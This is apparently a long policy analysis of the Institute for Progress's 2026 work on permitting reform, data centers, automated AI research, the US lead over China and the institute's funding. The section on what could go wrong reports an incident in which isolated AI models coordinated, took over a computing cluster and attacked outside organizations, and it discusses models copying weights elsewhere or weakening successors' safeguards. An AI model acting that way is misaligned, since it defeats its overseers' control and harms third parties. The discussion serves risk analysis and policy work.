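New data centers also need power plants and transmission lines, many of which need federal permits. On September 30, 2026, four senators from both parties released the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which would change how the government reviews these projects. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), by Aidan Mackenzie, called the bill the most ambitious attempt to streamline infrastructure permitting in modern American history.

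Congress had tried several times before to pass a permitting bill. The House passed the SPEED Act by 221 to 196 in December 2025. Reason (2025) reported that the American Clean Power Association withdrew its support after the bill's sponsor changed it to give the president more freedom to cancel recently approved projects. Democrats had little reason to make permits easier to get if President Trump could cancel the wind farms they wanted. The two lead Democratic negotiators in the Senate, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, paused talks because the administration was blocking offshore wind projects, according to the Institute for Progress' *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (2026).

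BAAJA covers twelve subjects, of which four matter most for data centers:

- **Environmental review.** The law narrows the definition of a "major federal action", which is what triggers review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). It also creates categorical exclusions for some gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and repairs that cost less than $10 million, Johansson (2026), in *BAAJA and NEPA*, explained. Another exclusion covers replacing the wires on existing power lines with better ones, according to R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026). The law limits lawsuits over reviews, but it also writes public comment into the statute.
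- **Certainty for permits.** Agencies face firm deadlines and have less power to hold up or cancel projects for political reasons. Developers get strong legal remedies if an agency breaks these rules.
- **Transmission.** The law supports lines between regions, faster connection of new power plants and technologies that carry more power on existing lines. It also gives the federal government "backstop" authority, which lets it approve an important line when the states along the route do not.
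- **Electricity bills.** Data centers have to pay for the costs they create.

*It's now or never for permitting reform in Congress* (Stapp, 2026) supports the limits on lawsuits with figures on solar projects that needed a full environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 64 percent of these projects, and developers eventually canceled 32 percent. The figures exclude the many solar projects that needed only a shorter review or none, which were presumably less controversial. They also don't show how many cancellations resulted from lawsuits.

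An ordinary data center on private land often needs no NEPA review, so the permitting law will help it mainly through the power supply. That help will take time. Even if the law halved the usual ten years needed to complete a new transmission line, it would do little for a data center that opens in 2028.

The Senate passed the bill 62 to 33 on November 19, with fourteen Democrats in favor (Henderson, *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House*, 2026). The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1 (Focal News, *House Sends Sweeping Environmental Permitting Overhaul to Trump's Desk*, 2026). Trump signed it on December 3, and CBS News described it as the biggest change to energy and infrastructure permitting in decades (*What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*, 2026).

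### The institute's part in the law

There is good evidence that the institute campaigned for BAAJA. Stapp's article ran as a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion three days before the House vote. The blog's author, Noah Smith, wrote that the institute had been "at the forefront of promoting and explaining" the bill. The law also contains much of what the institute wanted. In February its staff argued that a deal needed protection against political cancellations. In June, according to its newsletter, Schifman and Mackenzie proposed deadlines and narrower reviews under the National Historic Preservation Act, another law that BAAJA changes.

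It is harder to show that the institute changed the text. Heinrich and Whitehouse had broken off negotiations over canceled projects, so they knew about that problem without the institute's help. Many other groups also wanted the bill, including unions and much of the clean energy industry. Still, BAAJA is a statute, so it is a more lasting success for the institute than the overlap between its proposals and the AI Action Plan. The chip bills the institute supported had not become law when Trump signed BAAJA.

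### Objections from environmental groups and tribes

*Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill* (Treisman, 2026) reported that environmental, historic preservation, public health and tribal groups urged the House to improve the bill or kill it. Stapp replied that BAAJA keeps all existing substantive protections, such as limits on pollution, and changes only procedure. That claim is too strong, because the institute itself says the law limits the conditions that agencies can impose on hydropower dams and lets states take over some federal duties under the Endangered Species Act. *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (Treisman, 2026) reported that BAAJA weakens several major environmental and preservation laws.

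*Affordability and jobs act passes Senate* (Huntington, 2026) reports tribes' objection that the bill removes requirements to consult them. Mackenzie's guide describes the change to historic preservation almost the opposite way, as putting consultation into law. Both can be partly right, because the same part of BAAJA gives agencies more discretion and limits court review. A tribe may therefore have a right to be heard but less chance of stopping a project if the agency ignores its views.

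Climate advocates disagreed about the bill. Symons (2026), in *This is not the permit reform deal that was advertised*, warned that it would let Trump block future presidents from acting on climate change. A rule that stops Trump from canceling an approved wind farm can also stop a later president from canceling an approved oil project. Nelder (2026), in *TT#17*, accepted that fossil fuel projects would benefit, but expected better transmission and protection from federal interference to help clean energy more. The bill's effect will depend on what companies want to build, and wind and solar farms usually need new transmission lines more than gas plants do.

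Some opponents wanted to wait until January, when Democrats would take control of the House. Representative Jared Huffman, who was in line to lead its natural resources committee, thought Congress should keep the transmission provisions and drop the changes to environmental laws. Whitehouse answered that there was "no guarantee" of another compromise that could pass the Senate, according to *On Anti-BAAJA Bullshit* (Trembath, 2026). This was a strong reply, because Trump could still have vetoed a bill written mainly for Democrats.

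The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argued that agencies need money and staff to carry out the law. A deadline does not help much if nobody is available to do the review. The institute's founders made state capacity one of their main themes in 2022, so this criticism fits their own view of government.

### Opt-in zones and a grid fund

Permitting reform does not give residents a reason to want a data center. In August IFP proposed special industrial zones that communities could choose to join. The state and affected local governments would first have to approve a zone in a public process. Federal agencies would then check its energy supply, security and environmental suitability. Projects in the zones they selected would get faster permits.

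A developer would have to sign an enforceable agreement with the community before it could use the faster permits. The agreement could include direct payments, guaranteed property taxes, apprenticeships, money for schools or computing time for a local university. Congress would pay for independent advisers so that a small rural county would not have to negotiate alone against a large company's lawyers.

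This is a clear change from the Special Compute Zones of 2025, where the government would have picked the sites and might have overridden state environmental rules. It is also a better answer to residents than a promise of national benefits, because they could refuse. But a county government may approve a zone that the people living closest to the site oppose, and payments to schools would not reduce generator noise. The agreements would have to limit noise, water use and pollution to address those complaints.

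The offer may also be too weak to attract developers. Those building on private land may not need many federal permits, and they could look for a county that asks for less. Adding faster grid connections would make the zones more attractive.

Ratepayer advocates worry that households will pay for equipment that only data centers need. Supporters reply that a large new customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents of fixed costs per kilowatt-hour. A data center that buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours would lower this to 8.3 cents if the utility needed no new equipment. If the utility had to spend another $300 million a year to serve the data center and spread that cost over all its customers, the figure would rise to 10.8 cents. In the proposal, Schifman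 accepts that bills can fall only if data centers pay the extra costs they cause.

In March 2026 leading AI companies signed a pledge with the Trump administration to pay for new power supply and grid upgrades for their data centers, whether or not they use the electricity, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Spotlight BYOG* (2026). A pledge is hard to enforce, so the cost rules in BAAJA are a stronger protection. IFP also wanted the law to require developers in the zones to build, bring or buy enough new generation.

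Another risk is that a utility builds lines for a data center that never opens. To cover this, IFP proposed a Grid Infrastructure Fund. Developers that joined would pay the cost of serving their own data centers and contribute to an insurance pool that would protect other customers if a promised project was abandoned. In return, the fund would buy scarce equipment in bulk, use federal credit to lower borrowing costs, and coordinate investment in power plants, lines and factories for grid equipment.

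IFP estimated that the largest technology companies alone could put $15–25 billion into the fund over five years. That is about 2 to 4 percent of the $670 billion they were expected to spend on computing in 2026, so they could easily afford it. The insurance would be hardest to provide in an AI downturn, when many companies might cancel projects at once and the fund could run out. IFP did not explain how large the fund would have to be to survive this.

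Neither the zones nor the fund is among the twelve subjects in the institute's guide to BAAJA, so both would apparently need another bill.

### Fewer data centers as a safety measure

Some people want fewer data centers because they want AI to advance more slowly, and a limit on construction would eventually limit the computing power available for AI research.

IFP took the risks seriously but rejected a ban, arguing that it would also take computing power away from medical research, cyberdefense and work on AI safety. A ban could also shrink the American lead over China, leaving the United States with less influence in any negotiation about AI risks. IFP would rather limit particular kinds of AI research once they become dangerous.

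State moratoriums are a poor safety measure because a company can build the same data center in another state. A national ban would be more effective, but companies could keep using their existing data centers and might build new ones abroad. Supporters of a ban still have one good argument against IFP's alternative: inspectors can see data center construction, whereas IFP itself says that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure how fast AI research is becoming automated.

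## Automated AI research and the US lead over China, August to October 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI R&D is any use of AI systems to speed up the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Full automation means AI systems run the whole process.

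The institute answered the letter on August 6 with the report that contains its 23 recommendations, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) divided the letter into three claims: AI companies are close to fully automating their research, doing so would pose serious risks, and an option to "pace" is a good way to address those risks. The letter gave no specific justification for any of these, so the institute's staff looked for evidence themselves. They concluded that the claim about automation had "some empirical support" and that they could not rule out the other two. A later revision of the report dropped the word "some".

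### How close companies are to automating research

AI research takes both software engineering, such as writing code for an experiment, and what IFP calls research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth running.

For engineering, the institute relied partly on METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimates how long a task would take a person and checks whether a model can complete it. The length of the tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, if models can do a day's work now, they will be able to do a month's work in about two and a half years. Researchers at Anthropic also found that the company's models clearly beat people at speeding up AI training when given the same fixed time.

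The evidence on taste is weaker. Anthropic reported that over eight months its models became much better at open-ended problems from its own technical staff. In another project, its models spent several days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. But two people are a tiny comparison group, and most research questions don't have a score that a model can try to raise. Most of this evidence also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in its models looking capable.

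Forecasts of full automation differ by several years. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that AI might be able to build its successors without people in one or two years. In METR's simple forecasting model, AI does more than 99 percent of AI R&D tasks by 2032.

Automating AI research might not speed up progress by much. Experiments need computing power no matter how quickly a model can design them, and discoveries may get harder to make. IFP also warned that gains on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work. In August, Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, but the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup in its own data.

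Much of the information that could settle the question stays inside the companies. IFP wants them to publish how much research they hand over to AI, how often people review that work, and how far their internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. It thinks the commercial and geopolitical concerns about publishing this are manageable, but it does not recommend requiring it by law. Companies may well leave out the most important figures if disclosure is voluntary.

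### What could go wrong

Automated research could make existing dangers arrive sooner and leave people with less oversight of how new models are developed. IFP described three ways this might cause serious harm.

One risk is that new kinds of attack could arrive before anyone has built a defense. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos was a large jump in hacking ability, but defenders got some time to patch software first. In the worst case the institute considered, jumps of that size would come every week or even every day. The institute is more worried about biology than software, as it was in the Launch Sequence.

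Companies could also lose control of their models. During the July incident at OpenAI, copies of models that were supposed to be isolated exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They shared flaws they had found in common software, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organizations. OpenAI could still shut the models down once it noticed, because they were running on its own servers. A company could not do that if a model had copied its weights to rented servers elsewhere. A model in charge of building its successor could also weaken the successor's safeguards.

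The remaining danger is that one company keeps a much stronger model for itself and uses it to gain economic or political power. IFP called this risk speculative but cited two precedents, the Dutch East India Company's violent nutmeg monopoly and the tobacco industry's deception about smoking. These show that companies abuse power when they have it, but not that automated research would give a company that much power.

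### How the institute would pace research

"Pacing" can mean almost anything from a reporting rule to a worldwide halt. The version that IFP proposed works like this:

1. The government and companies specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and set a threshold for each.
2. As long as nobody passes a threshold, research continues as before.
3. If somebody does, the government encourages companies to move researchers and computing power out of that research.
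4. Some of those resources go to wider use of AI, by running existing models for more customers or building new applications.
5. The rest goes to making models safer and society more resilient, so that automated research can continue with less risk.

AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The institute thinks clear thresholds could also help people who disagree about the future reach a deal. Someone who thinks runaway progress is impossible loses little by agreeing to a limit they believe nobody will ever reach.

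Choosing the thresholds is harder. IFP's examples were an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, one that designs an effective biological weapon somebody could make with cheap equipment, and a certain amount of harm from misbehaving models. All three thresholds would be crossed only when the danger had already arrived. A limit on how fast models improve would give more warning, but it would be harder to connect to any particular harm, and some companies would have to slow down unnecessarily.

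The proposal also does not say what would make a company comply. The institute wants CAISI to write guidelines that include a plan for moving people and computing power while keeping the companies commercially viable. It does not ask the government or the companies to commit to following the guidelines, and it says that automation does not yet justify any such commitment. It sees the main value in having planned for the "day after" an explosion in capabilities. That is a sensible reason to write a plan, but a company in the lead on that day would have strong reasons to ignore it.

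### Two recommendations against the institute's own criteria

Because so much is uncertain, the institute limited itself to policies it considered "low-regret". IFP set five criteria. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small;
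- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse.

Mandatory incident reporting does well on most of these. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose what happened in July. Reporting puts little burden on developers and is useful whether or not AI research becomes fully automated.

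The criterion about cautious companies is the hardest to meet, because a company that watches its models closely will find more incidents to report. After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic searched for similar attacks by its own models and found three. A careless competitor that never searched would have reported none. Congress could reduce this problem by keeping some reports confidential and punishing companies that fail to monitor their models.

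Tighter controls on chip exports fit the criteria much less well. One criterion is to target only dangerous development, but these controls restrict everything a Chinese buyer might do with a chip, from medical research to weapons design. They also slow the spread of AI in China and, through licensing, in some other countries. They cost American companies little while chips are scarce, but would cost them more if supply caught up with demand. Export licensing also gives officials a lot of discretion, which companies lobby hard to influence, as the Megaspeed affair suggests.

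Controlling chip sales is a low-regret policy only for people who already think China should have less computing power, though there may still be good reasons to do it.

### Checking that others keep to a limit

A company that slows down alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Within the United States, the threat of legal action might hold companies to a common limit. An agreement with China would need a way to check compliance, which today would probably mean large-scale inspections or switching off data centers. IFP warned that without better ways to check compliance, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

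The institute therefore proposed an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead together with industry. The consortium's researchers would develop ways to check what a data center is doing without seeing the owner's data or code.

One way to detect the training of a large model is to meter electricity use. Training makes thousands of chips work in step, which produces large peaks in power use. Running a finished model for customers usually draws less power, and more evenly. A cheater could try to disguise training as ordinary use or tamper with the meter, and nobody yet knows how well the method would work against such attempts.

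Another method works like a tax audit. A company declares the jobs it has run, and an automated system repeats a small random sample to check whether the results match. If the system repeats 1 percent of all jobs, a company that misreports 50 has about a 40 percent chance of getting caught, and one that misreports 500 has a 99 percent chance. Sampling is therefore more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. It can't expose a data center that the company never declared, so IFP also wants intelligence agencies to track large clusters abroad with satellites, informants and records of chip shipments.

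None of this is ready. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification, and most of the promising ideas don't have a working prototype. A single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million, so the consortium would lend researchers hardware. It would also offer small prizes for solving well-defined problems and hold a larger contest. Teams in the contest would run clusters of up to about a megawatt, sign mock agreements on how to use them, and win money for cheating undetected or for catching others who cheat.

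Finally, the consortium would build a pilot data center to show that the methods work together at a reasonable cost. The pilot would be separate from the high-security facility the institute wants for protecting model weights, because equipment that lets outsiders check a data center can also give attackers a way in.

Some limits may never be verifiable. IFP mentioned a rule that would allow a type of training only if it makes models safer. Checking compliance would require knowing the purpose of the work as well as what the chips are doing. Timing is a bigger problem, because AI research could be fully automated around 2028 if the companies' own forecasts are right, and a field of 50 people is unlikely to produce a verification system that Washington and Beijing both trust by then.

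### Where the eight-month lead comes from

The institute also wants to lengthen the American lead over China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in Noahpinion, the institute's staff wrote that a longer lead would allow more time to manage the risks and give the United States more leverage.

IFP says the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. This fits its older estimates that American companies would produce 43 to 111 times as much as Huawei in 2026.

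But Chinese developers can use far more computing power than Chinese factories supply, so the US advantage in access is only about tenfold. IFP blames approved chip sales, smuggling, orders that front companies place with foreign factories, and chips rented in other countries. It attributes a US lead of about eight months in what AI models can do to this advantage. Stricter controls could raise the advantage to well over a hundredfold and add "several months" to the lead. Ending adversarial distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, could add about seven more months. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years.

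IFP did not show how these figures add up, and it referred to forthcoming work for the tenfold estimate. Eight months and seven make fifteen, so stricter controls would have to add at least nine. A rough calculation can convert months of lead into a difference in computing power. The computing power used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and IFP says better methods cut the amount needed for a given result at least tenfold a year. Together, these are equivalent to a fiftyfold annual increase in computing power. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about seven months, so a developer with a tenth of the computing power should be about seven months behind.

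That is close to the institute's eight months. Increasing the advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold would add another seven months, for a total of 22. Reaching two years would require an advantage of about two hundredfold and a complete stop to distillation. "Over two years" is therefore possible on the institute's numbers, but only under nearly ideal conditions.

If the difference in computing power explains seven months of the eight-month US lead, as the same calculation implies, distillation doesn't seem to have erased much of the lead. It could have erased seven months only if American developers have some other large advantage, such as better researchers or better data.

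### How much distillation matters

American developers now spend a lot of computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A competitor can skip much of this work by collecting the finished answers and training its own model on them, a technique called distillation. It is normal for a company to distill its own models, but doing this to a rival's model without permission is called "adversarial" distillation.

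US officials have little doubt that Chinese companies are training their models on American ones. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign to make up for a large and growing shortage of computing power. A joint report released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models" and that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. After federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that analysts had other explanations for the narrowing gap. Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of the chips they have.

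The evidence for the seven-month figure is weaker than the evidence that distillation happens. IFP attributes the figure to an American industry estimate, and American AI companies benefit if the government helps them stop competitors from copying. The estimate also depends on an assumption about what Chinese developers would do without distillation. They could buy more training data or use more of their own computing power for reinforcement learning, and either would make up some of the seven months.

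The institute's remedies also probably would not stop distillation completely. IFP wants the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to assure AI companies that they can share information about attackers without breaking antitrust law, and it wants CAISI to help write guidelines for safeguards. Both ideas would take little effort and are worth trying. But a question from someone copying a model can look exactly like a question from a paying customer, and a company that blocks too many suspicious users will lose real customers.

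The institute argues that chip controls also limit distillation. A small model can learn only a limited amount from a much larger one, so a company without enough chips to train and run large models gains less from copying other companies' models.

### Other estimates of the lead

Most estimates from 2026 are close to the institute's. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that China is "generally considered to be about seven months behind", according to *AI competition with China continues to heat up*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. In November Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the US was six to nine months ahead and had roughly seven times as much computing power. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation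 might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

The phrase "generally considered" suggests that some of these people are repeating one another, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Moonshot AI claimed that its Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. If so, the US would have almost no lead, but a company's description of its own product is weak evidence. Benchmarks may also overstate Chinese models' abilities if their developers train with those tests in mind. Comparisons of public models leave out American companies' unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer.

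In Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership*, John Villasenor questioned whether such a lead means much. He argued that two countries only months apart are, for practical purposes, "in a dead heat", and that their rate of progress matters as much as their position. That is surely right over decades, but it is less convincing if AI is about to speed up AI research, because a few months could then include several advances as large as Mythos.

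A Lawfare article objected more sharply that the US lead over China had narrowed after three years of tightening controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and that trying to keep the lead by denying China technology may have sped this up. As evidence, it cited the growth of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

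Those figures mostly show that Chinese models are cheap and good enough for many jobs, not that they are as capable as American ones. Nobody can observe how far China would have come with unlimited chips, either. Still, the gap has narrowed despite a tenfold US advantage in computing power, so a larger advantage may not add as many months to the lead as the institute expects.

### Doubling the lead by the end of 2027

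On October 19 the Institute for Progress published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*. Its central claim is that federal agencies could double the current lead by the end of 2027 with powers they already have. Based on the August estimate of eight months, the lead would grow to about 16 months.

Several of the August recommendations would not need a vote in Congress. BIS could stop the sale of immersion lithography machines throughout China, tighten the limits on chip sales and rentals, and enforce its existing rules on foreign chip factories. It took some of these steps in November, when it restricted the rental of chips abroad and made it harder for front companies to order from foreign factories. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department could issue their antitrust guidance. According to the August figures, ending distillation would bring the US lead to 15 months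 even without new chip controls.

The deadline is very hard to meet, though. In October 2026, a Chinese developer eight months behind had roughly what American companies had in February. For the lead to be 16 months at the end of 2027, that developer could by then have reached only the American level of August 2026. Chinese companies would have to take more than 14 months to make the progress that American companies had made in about six. They would have to slow to less than half the American pace almost at once, while their existing chips and factories kept running.

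The starting point matters just as much. Suppose the true US lead in December 2026 was only three months, so that the best Chinese model matched the American level of early September. For the lead to reach 16 months by the end of 2027, Chinese developers would have to make no progress for a year. Doubling the lead to six months would be much easier, but the institute thought the United States already had a longer lead than that.

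Policy may also change before then. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, compared strict enforcement with a "transactional approach", in which Washington makes deals with Beijing over technology. Rhodium considered a middle path more likely than either. Such a path would probably leave open some of the gaps that the institute wants to close.

### Whether a longer lead buys time for safety

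Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If American companies halve their speed to work on safety and Chinese companies don't, China catches up in 16 months. With a two-year lead, American companies could keep to the slower pace for four years before China caught up. China might take even longer, since Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down too.

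IFP expects a longer lead to make caution easier to justify, and it probably would, since the fear of losing to China is one of the strongest arguments against slowing down. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete with one another, and a wider gap with China would not reduce that competition. The companies could spend the extra months racing each other. Preventing that would require a binding rule or an agreement among them, and the institute's guidelines are neither.

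AI companies also argue for a lead. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because the Chinese government could use powerful AI for repression on an unprecedented scale. The argument is serious, but it gives a company a reason to move as fast as it can, whereas the institute wants the lead partly so that companies can slow down. Both aims support the same export controls today, but they will conflict once someone passes a threshold.

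Another objection is that trying to extend the lead makes cooperation harder. In the same report, IFP asks Washington to cut off China's supply of chips and machines, gather intelligence on executives at Chinese AI labs, and work with Beijing on joint safety guidelines. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an agreement to limit AI research is another way to keep their country behind.

The institute replied that the United States and the Soviet Union verified nuclear agreements during the Cold War while competing in almost everything else. It also noted that American and Chinese companies signed the same safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. It wants the two governments to use the AI dialogue planned for September 2026 to start work on common guidelines and discuss which verification methods each would accept.

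Others also think that the United States can both compete and cooperate with China. Gina Raimondo, who ran the Commerce Department when BIS first restricted AI chips, argued in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* for outcompeting China while working with it on AI's dangers (Raimondo 2026). AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argued that if the United States is considering a slowdown, it must make a serious effort to ensure that China holds back too. On that view, chip controls give Washington leverage only if it is willing to relax them in exchange for limits it can verify. IFP did not say which controls it would give up.

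China's government might have its own reasons to agree to a limit on automated research, since it would slow the leading companies most, and those are American. For the same reason, it would be hard to win support for an agreement in Washington, where many people want the lead for its own sake.

Much also depends on whether China has the same goal as the US. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers care more about making models efficient and widely used than about reaching human-level AI first. Spending plans are consistent with this. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned $650 billion for 2026 alone. If Brookings is right, American companies could slow their riskiest research with less fear of a sudden Chinese breakthrough, even if their lead grew no larger.

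## Between safety organizations and deregulators: funders, allies and critics

The Institute for Progress agrees with many AI safety groups about chips and with many opponents of AI regulation about permits. By the fall of 2026, the two camps were arguing mainly about whether the government should set binding safety standards for AI companies and whether a federal law should override state AI laws. IFP takes no side on either question in the 23 recommendations of its August report.

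### Positions on eight issues

On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, and many other organizations sent Senate leaders a letter about AI safety. They wanted the government to set mandatory standards for advanced AI, require independent audits and let states pass stricter laws. The Institute for Progress did not sign the letter, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also campaigns for chip tracking, did, as did Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

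The libertarian Cato Institute wants nearly the opposite. In October, Londono argued for Cato in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal AI law could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. A month later, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), Londono predicted that members of the new Congress would want heavy regulation but would have to get it past a presidential veto, which left room for light rules.

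Other groups on this side have addressed chips and the pace of AI development. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute said in 2025 that letting China buy more advanced Nvidia chips would benefit the United States in the long term, according to the institute's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*. He added to the usual argument that bans help Chinese chipmakers, saying those companies would also sell their chips to other countries. The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, favors safety work but opposes a slowdown. It published *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030.

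In the table, a dash marks an issue with no statement to compare.

| Issue | Institute for Progress | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Cato Institute, unless another group is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports to China | Much tighter limits | Action against smuggling | R Street Institute: looser limits |
| Chip security | Easier exports for chips with location checks | Supports chip tracking | — |
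| Data center permits | Faster, with conditions on security and local consent | — | — |
| Skilled immigration | More of it, with better selection | — | Against six-figure H-1B fees |
| Transparency rules | Required by law for risk management and incidents | Not enough without binding standards | — |
| Licensing or approval before release | No position | Binding standards and independent audits | Light federal rules |
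| Federal override of state AI laws | No position | Against | For |
| Pacing | Plan for it now, with no commitment to carry it out | — | Center for Data Innovation: safer AI without a slowdown |

On transparency, IFP is fairly close to the safety groups. It wants Congress to make AI companies disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. According to IFP, three existing bills would do most of this:

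- The FRONTIER Act would make a company explain publicly how it considers risk before using a new model internally. The company would also send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report if an internal model showed, without being prompted, that it could substantially speed up or automate AI research.
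- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report security flaws, illegal conduct or dangers to the public.

IFP also wants a law requiring companies to publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this voluntarily.

The FRONTIER Act goes well beyond disclosure, but IFP treated the bill's other provisions, which are the most disputed, as outside the scope of the August report. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, the revised bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

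IFP's criteria for good policy do not settle whether it should support such a power. A rule that blocked only the most dangerous models would meet its test of targeting serious and irreversible harm. But IFP wants to avoid regulation that somebody could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A licensing system could have that effect if only the largest developers could afford to comply.

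IFP's criticism of the gaps in California's and New York's AI laws does not imply that Congress should override those laws. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

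IFP's silence on state laws fits its usual way of choosing issues, since many organizations already lobby on this one. It also lets the institute keep working with people on both sides. But a lawmaker who wants the institute's technical advice on the two biggest questions in AI legislation will not find it in the August report.

Some writers think the division into two camps is out of date. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in May that "doomers" and "accelerationists" no longer had to disagree about testing, because the Trump administration was starting to see that companies and agencies will adopt powerful models only if they trust them. Although Frazier is a fellow at the pro-growth Abundance Institute and has a position at Cato, the two wanted the president to use the Defense Production Act to survey AI companies every quarter about their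 most capable models, including unreleased ones. IFP would let companies choose whether to disclose most information about capabilities.

They were probably right that support for measuring AI had spread. This helps the institute, which has asked for better measurement since 2023. But the September letter and Londono's articles show that the two camps still disagreed about what the government should do with the results.

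### Who pays for the institute's work

The institute's largest known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly distributes the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2021, three months before the institute's public launch, Open Philanthropy awarded it $2,215,000 over a year and a half. The stated purpose was research and advocacy on issues including immigration and science. Open Philanthropy later recommended three more grants for general support, totaling $9,341,660 over three years. The four grants total about $11.6 million.

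The Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave the institute $480,000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. According to the forum, the institute's 2022 website also listed Bankman-Fried, Emergent Ventures, and the brothers Patrick and John Collison as donors.

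The Institute for Progress lists Open Philanthropy, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation as supporters on its Team page. The Sloan Foundation gave $248,730 in 2023 to connect federal agencies with researchers who study how science works.

The institute accepts no donations from corporations or foreign governments. This prevents the most direct conflict of interest, in which Nvidia or a data center company pays for a report about its own products, but still allows donations from people who became rich in technology or still have interests there. The Collisons run Stripe, which has many technology firms as customers, and John Arnold, the founder of Arnold Ventures, sits on Meta's board.

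Most of the institute's money is unrestricted, so its leaders can move staff to a new issue without asking a donor. This also makes it hard to tell from a grant's stated purpose what the money paid for. A donor that gives general support can still influence an organization by choosing whether to renew the grant, even if it never mentions a particular policy.

The Open Philanthropy grants of 2023 average $3.1 million a year. That is less than $90,000 for each of the 35 people on the institute's staff in May 2026, to cover salaries, rent and everything else. By then the institute must have had substantial money from other donors or later grants.

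Open Philanthropy has described its first grant to the institute as "founding support" and moved its innovation policy work into a new Abundance and Growth Fund in 2025. The fund also supports housing reform and the progress studies movement, according to Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth*. Coefficient Giving notes that Matt Clancy, who leads the $120 million fund, used to work at the institute. The institute's *Team* page also lists Clancy as a senior fellow. These close ties between donor and recipient are a good reason for the institute to publish the size of each new grant.

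### The board and fellows

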